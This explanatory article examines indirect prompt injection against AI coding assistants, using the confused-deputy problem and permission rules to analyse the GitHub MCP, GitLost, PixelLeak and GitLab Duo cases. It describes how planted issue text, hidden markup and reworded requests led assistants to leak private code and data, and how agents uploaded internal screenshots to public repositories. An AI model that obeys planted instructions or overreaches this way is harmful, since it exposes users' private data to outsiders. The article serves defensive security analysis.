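# AI assistants acting on text written by people with different permissions

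## Who wrote the text, who is reading it and whose permissions the assistant uses

AI assistants built into code hosts, wikis, chat tools and ticket trackers read text that many people wrote, and act with permissions that most of those people lack. Such an assistant combines a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives, with tools that let the model's output open files, post comments or change records. The platforms had permission rules long before the assistants arrived. For example, anyone may comment on a public project, but only a maintainer may change its code. An assistant lets people get around those rules, because someone who may only comment can write a comment that causes a privileged account to act. This technique is usually called indirect prompt injection. The systems architect Norm Hardy described the underlying weakness, which is much older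 than language models, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Suppose a stranger opens an issue thread, the discussion page for one bug, in a public software project. The stranger reports that large uploads fail and pastes in a log. A past contributor replies with a guess at the cause. After two good patches, the maintainer gave this contributor permission to label and close issues, but not to change code. The maintainer then writes that any fix must keep the old configuration format, and asks an assistant to read the thread and prepare a fix.

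From their own accounts, the stranger can read the public code and comment, the past contributor can also label and close issues, and the maintainer can also push code and read a private repository where the maintainer's company keeps unreleased security fixes. The assistant can do whatever the maintainer can, and once it has read the three comments, any of them may affect what it does next. Suppose the stranger's log includes an instruction to fetch files from the private repository, and the assistant follows it. The platform serves the files because the maintainer has permission to read them, although it would refuse the same request from the stranger's account.

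An author is the person or account that wrote text the assistant reads. The viewer is the person who asks the assistant for something, and whose permissions it often uses. An outsider is an author who lacks permissions that the assistant holds during the run. In the thread, the maintainer is both an author and the viewer. The other two authors are outsiders because neither has permission to push code.

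### One stream for instructions and data

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing someone else's task. It works because the operator's standing instructions, the maintainer's request, the three comments and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together". *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls the result context flattening, where text from a web page sits beside the user's commands and the model has little ability to rank one below the other.

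Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent protection. According to the agency's explanation in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to treat a model as "inherently confusable" and to expect some risk to remain whatever product they buy.

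An assistant also can't simply ignore every instruction that an outsider wrote. A good bug report consists largely of instructions, such as which version to install, which command to run and what size of file to upload. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a cooking assistant should follow the oven temperature on a recipe page, but an agent that summarises customer emails should not obey an email that tells it to send all the customer data to an outside address. They therefore count an event as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction behind the action came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the task that the user set.

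Models vary widely in how often they comply. Lan and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, in 480 runs with instructions planted in web pages, and it sent out secrets with a probability of about 0.89. That figure is close to a worst case, because the secrets were in plain view in the model's input and the system prompt was minimal. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models of the sort that firms run at high volume attempted the action at a mean rate of 60%, flagship models did so at 19%, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Better models help, but an outsider can reword a comment and post it again. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, consider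 a failure rate of a few percent unacceptable when the action is irreversible.

### Hardy's compiler

The events in Hardy's account took place at Tymshare, a company whose customers ran programs on shared computers. One of those programs was a compiler, stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote these to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a valid licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

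Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. A ban on output to other directories would have blocked legitimate uses. A check for the name SYSX would have blocked people who were entitled to write there, and a check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare kept adding clauses to its rule for opening files until the rule contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence on its directory, and could not specify which one a particular write relied on. He used the term "confused deputy" for such a program, which uses its own authority to serve someone who lacks that authority.

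Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities before opening a file. Some programs soon needed more than two, and some authorities covered things other than files. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. Each write would then use the authority that came with the request for it.

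In the assistant's case, the outsider makes no request. Hardy's customer ran the compiler and gave it a file name, whereas the stranger only posted text in the issue thread, possibly weeks before the maintainer asked for anything. Surapani and colleagues list this among the differences from Hardy's case. Others they list are that authority is spread across users, operators and services, and that a probabilistic model chooses the action. A compiler also has separate code for writing statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can give each piece the right authority, but a model generates every tool call by the same process from all of the text at once. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which sentence caused a given call is an open research problem.

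The Record, reporting on the NCSC's guidance, says that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. Surapani and colleagues, however, think capabilities could remove the problem by design, although they found no agent framework that enforces them throughout. If the maintainer's assistant held a capability for one code branch and nothing else, no comment by the stranger could get it into the private repository. But the same model would still read both the maintainer's request and the stranger's log, and it could use the same capability to push to that branch on behalf of either person.

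### When the person asking lacks the permission

Some recent work uses "confused deputy" for a different situation. Siu and colleagues formally define it as an agent accessing a resource at the request of an authenticated user, when the agent has permission to access that resource and the user does not. In their example, an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, so the employee gets the figures. The wrongdoer here is the viewer, whereas in the issue thread the viewer has every permission and an author causes the trouble.

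The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the salary type of failure. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's record by number and received it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the current patient's own record. The direct request now failed, but a hidden note in an uploaded file still made the assistant reveal the other patient's record. Quarkslab finally prevented this with a few lines of ordinary code inside the tool, which compared the requested patient with the logged-in user.

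Having the tool check who is logged in is easy and reliable, but it would not protect the maintainer. The maintainer is the person logged in and is allowed to read the private repository and push code, so the check would pass. To stop the stranger, the tool would need to check who wrote the text that led to the call.

### The viewer's permissions, a service account or a workflow's token

What an outsider stands to gain depends on the credentials that the platform gives to the run.

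In the simplest arrangement, the assistant runs with the viewer's permissions, so it can read and change only what the viewer can. This is enough in the salary case, because the database denies the assistant access just as it would deny the employee. With planted text, the protection depends on who asks. Hostile text in the upload bug thread gains its author almost nothing if another stranger asks about the bug. The same text can lead to code changes if the maintainer asks, so an attacker only has to wait for someone with more permissions to ask about the thread.

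Other assistants use a service account, a non-human account with standing permissions that do not depend on who is asking. Companies favour it because one set of credentials serves every employee. But a viewer, or the author of any text the assistant reads, can then obtain information that only the service account may access. A service account also makes it harder to trace actions to a person. Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving service can identify the agent but not the scope that a human delegated to it, and they cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

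An agentic workflow is an automated job in which a model chooses the steps. It starts on a platform event, such as a new issue, and has no viewer. The job receives a token, a temporary credential whose rights are set in the workflow's configuration. On a public project, a stranger may be able to start the job by opening an issue and also supply the text the model works from. The token's short life offers little protection, because the attack happens while the job is running. Surapani and colleagues write that a valid token shows that a call comes from a known program, but not whether the call belongs to the task. Limiting the token's rights in the configuration helps much more than giving it a short life.

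Under any of these arrangements, the software could still check each call before it takes effect. Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All of them let developers decide which tools the model may call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permitted. In a test with an imitation shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number was in the right format. Developers can add the check themselves, and the audit covers only the published code, not what the companies run on their own servers.

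### The strict rule

Integrity is how far text or data may be trusted to influence actions, and confidentiality is who may learn it. The two vary independently. The stranger's log has low integrity and no confidentiality, since anyone can read it. The maintainer's comment is just as public but has high integrity, and the unreleased security fixes are high in both. It is an integrity failure if the stranger's log causes a push to the project, and a confidentiality failure if the unreleased fixes appear in a public comment. A confidentiality failure doesn't require an attacker, since an assistant can leak a private file by quoting it in a public reply because it answers the question.

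In 2003, Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* set out a rule for programs in a similar position. It addressed a flaw in how Java and Microsoft's .NET decided what code could do. Those systems allowed only what every currently active piece of code had the right to do, so code that had finished and returned a result no longer counted. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. Because the plug-in has finished by the time of the deletion, the check passes and the program deletes the password file. Like the stranger in the issue thread, the plug-in only supplies text.

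Abadi and Fournet proposed basing a program's current rights on all the code that has run. Whenever new code runs, those rights shrink to the ones the new code also holds, and they stay reduced after it returns. Low-water-mark integrity models apply the same idea to data. A process starts at a high integrity level, drops to the level of the least trusted data it reads, and can then modify only data at or below that level.

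Carried over to assistants, with authors in place of pieces of code, the rule has two halves. A run may do only what every author who influenced it may do, the viewer included. Its output may go only to people who may read all of its inputs. If R(p) stands for the rights of person p, and D(x) for the set of people who may read input x, then:

- rights of the run = R(viewer) ∩ R(author 1) ∩ … ∩ R(author n)
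- permitted recipients = D(input 1) ∩ … ∩ D(input m)

The sign ∩ means "what all of these have in common", so adding an author or input can shrink the result but never enlarge it. The second line matches the data isolation condition in Siu and colleagues' framework, which requires every source of a piece of data to have permission to send it to every recipient. For the upload bug, the first line gives the following:

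| Action | Stranger | Past contributor | Maintainer | Run that has read the maintainer and the past contributor | Run that has read all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the issue | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Label or close the issue | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Push code to the project | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Read the private repository | no | no | yes | no | no |

Without the rule, the run has the maintainer's permissions throughout. The rule ensures that text from the stranger or the past contributor can lead only to actions that its writer could have taken anyway. Nobody has to detect hostile text or guess how it affected the model.

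The rule about recipients is needed when the assistant searches the private repository for an earlier fix before it opens the thread. Opening the thread reduces the assistant's rights, but the private code is already in the model's input, and the assistant may still comment because even a stranger may. The rule about rights alone would therefore allow a public reply containing the private code. The rule about recipients prevents this because only the maintainer and some colleagues may read everything that went into the reply.

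The rule still has gaps. A comment under the maintainer's name carries more weight than the stranger's own comment would, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid the assistant from posting one. The rule also covers only what the assistant does, so a maintainer who reads a misleading summary may still push a bad fix by hand.

The drawback, as the table shows, is that an assistant that has read the bug report can no longer push the fix the maintainer wanted. Reading the past contributor's guess would also have prevented it from pushing the fix. Reading a comment that contains only "same problem here" removes as many rights as reading an attack would. Most of the work that people give these assistants involves reading something an outsider wrote and then doing something the outsider isn't allowed to do. For example, a support assistant that has read a customer's ticket could not open the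 internal notes needed to answer it.

Researchers met the same problem in ordinary software. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe history-based access control as safe but liable to stop authorised code from running. In low-water-mark systems, a process that read one untrusted file could lose the right to modify the files it needed to finish its work, and only a restart could restore that right. The older strict-integrity models refused the untrusted read. In *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab considers these models even less usable, because someone has to choose the right level for each process in advance.

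Abadi and Fournet paired the rule with an operation named Accept, which lets trusted code run something untrusted, check the outcome and restore the lost rights. The trusted code thereby takes responsibility for the effect on the rest of the program. The counterpart for text is endorsement, in which a trusted person deliberately raises the integrity of someone else's words. For example, the maintainer might read the stranger's log, see nothing wrong with it and approve it for the assistant's use. That brings back some of the work the assistant was supposed to save. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which filter text by its author and hold back writes, are one attempt to provide protection with less work.

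Siu and colleagues relax the rule in another way. Their formula lets an outsider's text cause an action if the action serves the user's task, so a fix based on the stranger's log would be fine. A model must then judge what serves the task, and they concede that models may not do this reliably when someone is trying to mislead them. The formula also conflicts with one of their own examples, in which a recipe page tells the cooking assistant which payment card to use for the groceries. They class this as a violation, but the formula would allow it because the purchase serves the task. The equivalent in the issue thread is a stranger who recommends a particular software package to fix the upload bug.

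### Willison's three-part test

Willison offers a much simpler test for people who connect tools to a model themselves. An assistant is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an exit channel, meaning any way for data to leave the session. Exit channels include public comments, links that the user might click, and images that the user's browser loads from an outside address. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. The maintainer's assistant meets all three. So did the official GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data), through which a public issue could lead an assistant to private repositories.

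The test needs no labels or record of authors, and anyone can apply it in a minute, but it covers only data theft. If the maintainer's assistant in the example had no access to the private repository, it would pass because it would have no private data to lose. The stranger's log could still lead it to push a harmful change to a library that other people install, or to close a report about a security hole. Willison observes that vendors usually dealt with the attacks he collected by closing the channel that let data out. This fix leaves the model just as likely to follow the planted text, and it doesn't prevent harmful writes because they don't need that channel.

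Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, builds on Willison's test. It recommends that, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The push and the closed report both count as changing state. The rule's weak point is the word "sensitive", because someone has to decide which systems it covers. The maintainer's assistant reads a stranger's text and can change code, so under the rule it may not also have access to a sensitive system. An operator who reasons that public code holds no secrets will decide that a public repository isn't sensitive, and the stranger's text can then reach the project's users even though the assistant complies with the rule.

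## Public GitHub issues that led assistants to private repositories

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, carried out the theft that the upload bug thread makes possible. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how they connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account held a public demonstration repository with a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects.

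The researchers also played the stranger. In an issue on the public repository, they complained that the game's author deserved to be better known, and asked for a description of the author and the author's other work. Invariant Labs then had the developer make a harmless request, asking Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the issues in the Pacman repository and address them. When the model reached the stranger's issue, it read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before a maintainer accepts it. Because the repository was public, anyone could read the pull request, which disclosed the name of a private project, the developer's plan to move to South America and the developer's salary.

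### Why no permission check failed

GitHub's permission rules worked correctly from start to finish.

| Step | Whose permissions apply | Why GitHub allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue on the public repository | The stranger's | Any account may open one |
| The developer asks the assistant to deal with the issues | None | The request goes to the assistant, and GitHub plays no part |
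| The assistant reads the issues | The developer's | The developer may read the public repository |
| The assistant reads the private repositories | The developer's | The developer owns them |
| The assistant opens a pull request on the public repository | The developer's | The developer owns it |
| The stranger reads the pull request | None | The repository is public |

GitHub decided whether to allow each request based on the account that made it and the repository it named. It kept no record that the text in the pull request came from a private repository, or that a stranger's issue had prompted the assistant to look there. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything in the case as "working as designed".

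The strict rule from the previous section would have stopped this flow in two places. After reading the issue, the assistant could not have opened a private repository. If it had opened one earlier for a legitimate reason, it could not have put the contents in a public pull request.

The developer was the only remaining safeguard. Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A developer who kept the prompts would have seen requests to read some of their own files and to open a pull request on their own project, neither of which looks odd after an instruction to address the issues. To notice the leak, the developer would have had to read the whole proposed text before approving it and see that it included the salary.

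Invariant Labs also reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack, but it gives no figures and sells a competing product. Its demonstration is better evidence that existing defenses can fail, because the attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, which had extensive safety training, even though the planted text was quite crude. Willison writes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that he had expected this kind of problem when users combined several MCP servers that together met the three conditions of his test, but GitHub's server met all three on its own. He says he doesn't know the best fix.

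### One repository per session

Invariant Labs' main remedy is a rule for software that checks every call between the assistant and the MCP server. Once a session has made a GitHub call that names one repository, the rule rejects any later call that names a different one. In the demonstration, the rule would have kept the assistant from opening the private repositories, because it had already read the issues of the Pacman repository. The rule is easy to enforce because it doesn't require judging the text or knowing who wrote it.

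Invariant Labs says the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries are narrow. The rule treats public and private repositories alike, so the maintainer in the upload bug thread could not ask the assistant to port a fix from one public library to another, let alone search the private repository for an earlier fix. Either job would take two sessions, and the maintainer would have to copy text between them by hand.

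The rule also doesn't prevent a stranger's issue from leading to a harmful change in the repository where it was posted, because that involves only one repository. And because the rule compares the repositories named in two calls, it can't catch a call that lists everything the account owns. Such a list could itself leak private information, since the pull request exposed the names of private repositories, among other things.

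In this demonstration, every read and write went through GitHub's server, which could have applied the one-repository rule itself. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, because the weakness lies in the agent system as a whole. That is true when an assistant reads from GitHub but leaks the data through another tool.

In August 2025, GitHub took the smaller step of scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and blocking those secrets from getting out (GitHub, 2025). This protects credentials, which do the most immediate damage when they leak. But the scan would have let Invariant Labs' pull request through, because the salary and emigration plan it exposed don't look like credentials.

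Someone also proposed an optional filter for the MCP server that would show the assistant only text from people who can push code. DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. In the upload bug thread, the filter would hide the bug report.

### GitLost: the same flow with nobody asking

In July 2026 Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, published a version of the attack that works without a developer asking the assistant for anything. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, then in technical preview. Teams using it describe a job in plain English, and a model carries it out inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs. *GitLost*, by Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment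 in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Most of this configuration looks careful. mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the public files and found that the workflow's declared permissions were read-only and covered only the repository it ran in. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, could propose a comment but not post it; a separate job did that after the model had finished. The workflow allowed no other kind of write. The access to private repositories came from a second, broader credential that the researchers had supplied to GitHub's MCP server.

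The planted issue was written to look like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. It included, among ordinary-looking items, a question about the contents of a file in a private repository. Assigning the issue started the workflow. The agent fetched that file and one from the public repository, and its reply appeared as a public comment. The private file held only a title and a line of test text, but the workflow could have published any file its credential gave access to.

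Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which is a little overstated. Opening an issue requires a free GitHub account, and a stranger cannot normally assign an issue. According to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned the issue themselves, although Levi says that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow started on every new issue, the attacker would not need anyone to assign it. In the attack Levi describes, nobody saw the reply until it was public, whereas Invariant Labs' attacker had to wait for a developer to ask about the issues, and that developer had a chance to refuse a tool call.

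GitLost also resembles the salary case from the previous section. The outsider asked a question publicly and got an answer from a program that had more access.

GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request when it was made on its own. The researchers tried variations until a small change of wording made the request look like the next part of an existing task, and the model complied. Accounts differ on which safeguard failed, though in both the defence relied on a judgement about wording. Expert Insights credits the earlier refusals to safeguards built into GitHub Copilot, which it names as the model in the test, while mcp.directory describes a separate detection job that scans proposed output before anyone can see it.

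According to mcp.directory, a filter on authors was also running. If Noma posted the issue from an account with a role in the repository, that filter would have let it through as trusted text.

### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma had proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. Callahan (2026) later wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration but had issued no security advisory or public statement.

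GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March 2026 before the attack, is the closest thing to a position from GitHub itself. Its threat model for Agentic Workflows assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and will "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". Posting a private file in a public comment fits that description well.

Within a week, on 12 July, GitHub merged a pull request that lets a workflow opt out of two restrictions on moving data from private repositories to public places. This implies that the restrictions otherwise apply. Both are part of the gateway that connects a workflow's model to its tools. Judging by their names, one limits reading to public repositories and the other checks who can see the places a workflow writes to. In a follow-up, GitHub proposed that workflows in strict mode, the default, should be able to exempt individual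 tools but not switch off the restrictions altogether. The timing suggests a response to GitLost, but the gateway's specification already defined both restrictions, so the work may have begun earlier.

These restrictions are a coarse version of the strict rule about recipients, using "private" and "public" instead of lists of people. They would block Noma's comment however the outsider worded the issue. They would also stop a workflow from consulting a private design document before answering a public question, even when the organisation wants it to, which is presumably why GitHub provided the exemption.

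GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so protection still depends on how each team configures its workflow. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting GitLost by early September.

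### The platform, the model or the token

Several developers who commented on Noma's test issue objected that it showed no vulnerability in GitHub. One, quoted by mcp.directory, pointed out that the researchers had created a personal access token (a credential that a user issues to a program), given it access to private repositories and then handed it to an AI.

GitHub's documentation supports the objection. The token that GitHub automatically gives every workflow cannot access other repositories, according to GitHub's *Token Reference*. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that someone has to add a personal access token or an app's credentials before a workflow can read another private repository. If Noma had used only the automatic token, the same issue would have leaked nothing from other repositories whatever the model did, which no improvement to the model can guarantee.

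The platform's defaults made matters worse. Workflows have an optional setting that limits which repositories the model may read. When a team leaves it out, GitHub lets the model read every repository that the token can reach. GitHub's guide to its reading tools also lists "All repositories" as an option when creating the token. In the notes to another code change, GitHub explains that when a workflow may read all repositories, the tools outside GitHub's own server accept every write. Noma's compiled workflow had that permissive value. A team gets the same arrangement if it skips the optional setting and issues one token for the whole organisation because that is less work than issuing one per job.

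The July change further weakens GitHub's position. GitHub runs the gateway that handles both reads from private repositories and comments on public ones, so it can block the two from being combined for every customer at once.

The model failed too, since it answered a question that it had refused when it was worded more plainly. But Levi, like the NCSC, doesn't expect a cure in the model itself. He told SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, that the mitigations rely instead on isolation, staged review and narrow credentials. He thinks the danger comes from giving the agent permissions across the whole organisation while it takes input from a public page.

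The critics are mostly right about the cause of GitLost. A job that answers public issues seldom needs to read every private repository, and the easiest fix is to remove that access. They are less convincing when they conclude that GitHub bears no responsibility, because a default setting should not let one common shortcut publish private files. mcp.directory guesses that "more than zero" organisations have such a setup, but nobody has published a count.

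That verdict doesn't apply to the developer Invariant Labs described, who owned the private repositories and had good reasons to let an assistant work in them. A token limited to the Pacman game's repository would have prevented the leak. But the developer would then need a separate token for each project and would have to switch between them, which amounts to the one-repository rule.

### PixelLeak: a leak without an attacker

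Both demonstrations needed a hostile author, but the security company Glow found a much larger leak without one. *PixelLeak*, from September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published openly in more than 900 GitHub repositories. The organisations include a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies, though Glow does not name them.

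The developers had asked coding agents to change something visible in a program and attach screenshots for the colleagues reviewing it. GitHub's image upload for pull requests works only in a web browser, but coding agents work from a command line. Many agents got around this by putting the images in a public repository and linking to them from the private pull request, which made the screenshots visible to the public as well as the reviewers.

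Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers would see broken images if the files stayed in the private repository, because GitHub fetches such images without logging in. It was also trying to avoid adding extra files to the project. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a new public repository for them. Its reasoning did not address who else could see the images.

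Some of the images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published a utility company's billing records. A financial services firm exposed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week, and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

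Glow has a commercial interest in the finding, and it counted images without showing how many contained anything harmful. Around a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. People can run such a tool themselves, so agents may not have chosen to publish every image in the count. Still, the exposures happened at real companies, whereas Invariant Labs and Noma leaked only their own test data.

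The safeguards against outsiders don't prevent PixelLeak. The developer wrote the request, colleagues wrote the code, and the developer was entitled to create a public repository. A filter on authors would have let both the request and the code through. Under the strict rule, the agent could still have published, since everyone whose text it had read was allowed to. PixelLeak also passes Willison's three-part test and complies with Meta's Rule of Two, because the agents read nothing untrustworthy.

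Only the rule about recipients forbids uploading a screenshot of an internal billing screen to a public repository, because far more people can see the repository than are allowed to see that screen. To enforce the rule, software must identify the image as coming from private work and check who can see the destination before the upload.

GitHub's new gateway restrictions don't cover such cases, because they apply to Agentic Workflows, while the manufacturer's agent, for example, ran on an employee's laptop. The company's own security team would also have had difficulty finding the images. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under the employee's personal username, outside the organisation that the team monitors, and scanners for leaked secrets process text but not the contents of images. The manufacturer's billing records were still online when Glow contacted the company.

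## Hidden text in merge requests: GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat

Researchers got private code and private issues out of GitLab Duo Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat without either assistant posting anything. Both only answered questions, in a chat panel that only the viewer could see, which made them look safer than assistants that can open pull requests or post comments.

GitLab is a code host like GitHub, and it calls a proposed change a merge request. Its assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and helps developers understand and review code. In May 2025, the security company Legit Security published *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*. The company's researcher Omer Mayraz tested whether Duo would follow instructions planted in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in source code, and in commit messages (the notes developers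 attach to each saved change). Duo followed the instructions in all of these places because it analysed everything on the page to give a helpful answer. On a public project, a stranger can supply text for any of them by opening an issue, commenting or proposing a change.

### What the viewer sees and what the model receives

A viewer sees a comment as formatted text, but the model receives the underlying markup, including anything the formatting hides. Mayraz used this difference, and so did two researchers who reported faults in Duo through HackerOne, a service that pays people for finding security flaws: joaxcar (2024), in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, and rogerace (2025), in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*.

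| How the author hid the text | What the viewer saw | Who used it on GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| White lettering, made with the markup for formulas | Blank space | Legit Security |
| Unicode characters with no visible form | Nothing | Legit Security |
| Encoding as hexadecimal digits | A meaningless string | Legit Security |
| A folded section with an empty title | A section that looked empty | joaxcar |
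| A link with a separate label | Only the label | rogerace |

Before the June 2025 report in the table, rogerace had reported only the link trick to GitLab. GitLab closed that earlier report as informative, which was reasonable as long as only people read the comments, because text they couldn't see couldn't affect them.

If a platform removed hidden text before it reached the model, an attacker would have to use visible instructions, which a careful reader could notice. But people often ask an assistant about a long merge request because they don't want to read all of it, so visible instructions might work nearly as well.

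### An image address containing source code

Duo had the same access as the viewer. It could also look up a merge request that the viewer didn't have open, if it had the address. Legit Security hid an instruction in the source code of a merge request on a public project and then, playing the victim, asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo fetched the code changes from a merge request in a private project, encoded them as a string of characters, and put the string into the address of an image on a server that Legit Security controlled. When the victim's browser requested the image to display the answer, it sent the code to the server.

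Duo wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple markup language, and the chat panel converted them to HTML, the language of web pages, line by line as they arrived. This let HTML from the planted text, including the image, take effect before the structure of the whole answer was clear. The panel passed answers through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML. But DOMPurify is mainly meant to stop hostile scripts, which this attack didn't need, and by default it leaves images, forms and links in place.

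The attacker needed the address of the private merge request, according to CSO Online's *Prompt injection flaws in GitLab Duo highlights risks in AI assistants*, so they could not search blindly through everything the victim can read. This is weak protection, though. According to rogerace, merge request discussions commonly link to confidential issues, since an outsider learns nothing from the link alone.

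Eleven months before Legit Security contacted GitLab, joaxcar had shown nearly the same attack with a link instead of an image. Duo read a private issue and presented a harmless-looking link whose address contained the issue's text. The attack worked about one time in three, and the victim had to click the link. An image needs no click because browsers load images automatically.

Duo used the viewer's permissions to open the private merge request, and the viewer's browser sent its contents out. Displaying an answer is therefore an action the assistant takes with the viewer's authority, though nobody would expect it to ask for confirmation first. The strict rule about recipients would have let Duo show the private code to the viewer, who was allowed to read it, but not put the code in an image address, because whoever runs the image server would receive it too.

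The fault was well known by then. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* had listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples of chat products that leaked data through Markdown images. Researchers also used rendered links or images against Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### GitLab's patch

In the 2024 report, joaxcar distinguished two faults in Duo. Duo treated comments as part of its instructions, which joaxcar considered hard to fix because of how language models work. It also turned any web address into a working link, which was easy to fix outside the model. GitLab could stop displaying links, allow only links to approved domains, or warn users before they left the site.

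Legit Security reported its findings on 12 February 2025, and GitLab (2025) released the patched chat component on 7 April. The patch cleans links before the chat window displays them, except those to approved domains: GitLab's documentation, gitlab.com and the customer's own GitLab server. According to Legit Security, it also blocks images and forms that point to outside domains. One of GitLab's test prompts for the patch closely follows the wording of joaxcar's attack, so the patch was probably also a response to that report, almost thirteen months after it was made.

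The patch inconveniences users only slightly. Duo can no longer give them a working link to a library's documentation on another site, but it can still read everything it could before and answer questions about it. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule would also prevent a leak between projects, but it would inconvenience users much more.

But the patch deals only with the exit channel. Legit Security had also made Duo recommend code that included a malicious JavaScript package, present a link to a fake login page as safe, and assure a reviewer that a malicious merge request was harmless. The patch helps against only the second of these attacks, and only partly, because anyone can create a project on gitlab.com and fill it with harmful code. Even with a similar patch, the stranger in the upload bug thread could get the assistant to recommend a package with a back door, which the maintainer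 has full permission to install.

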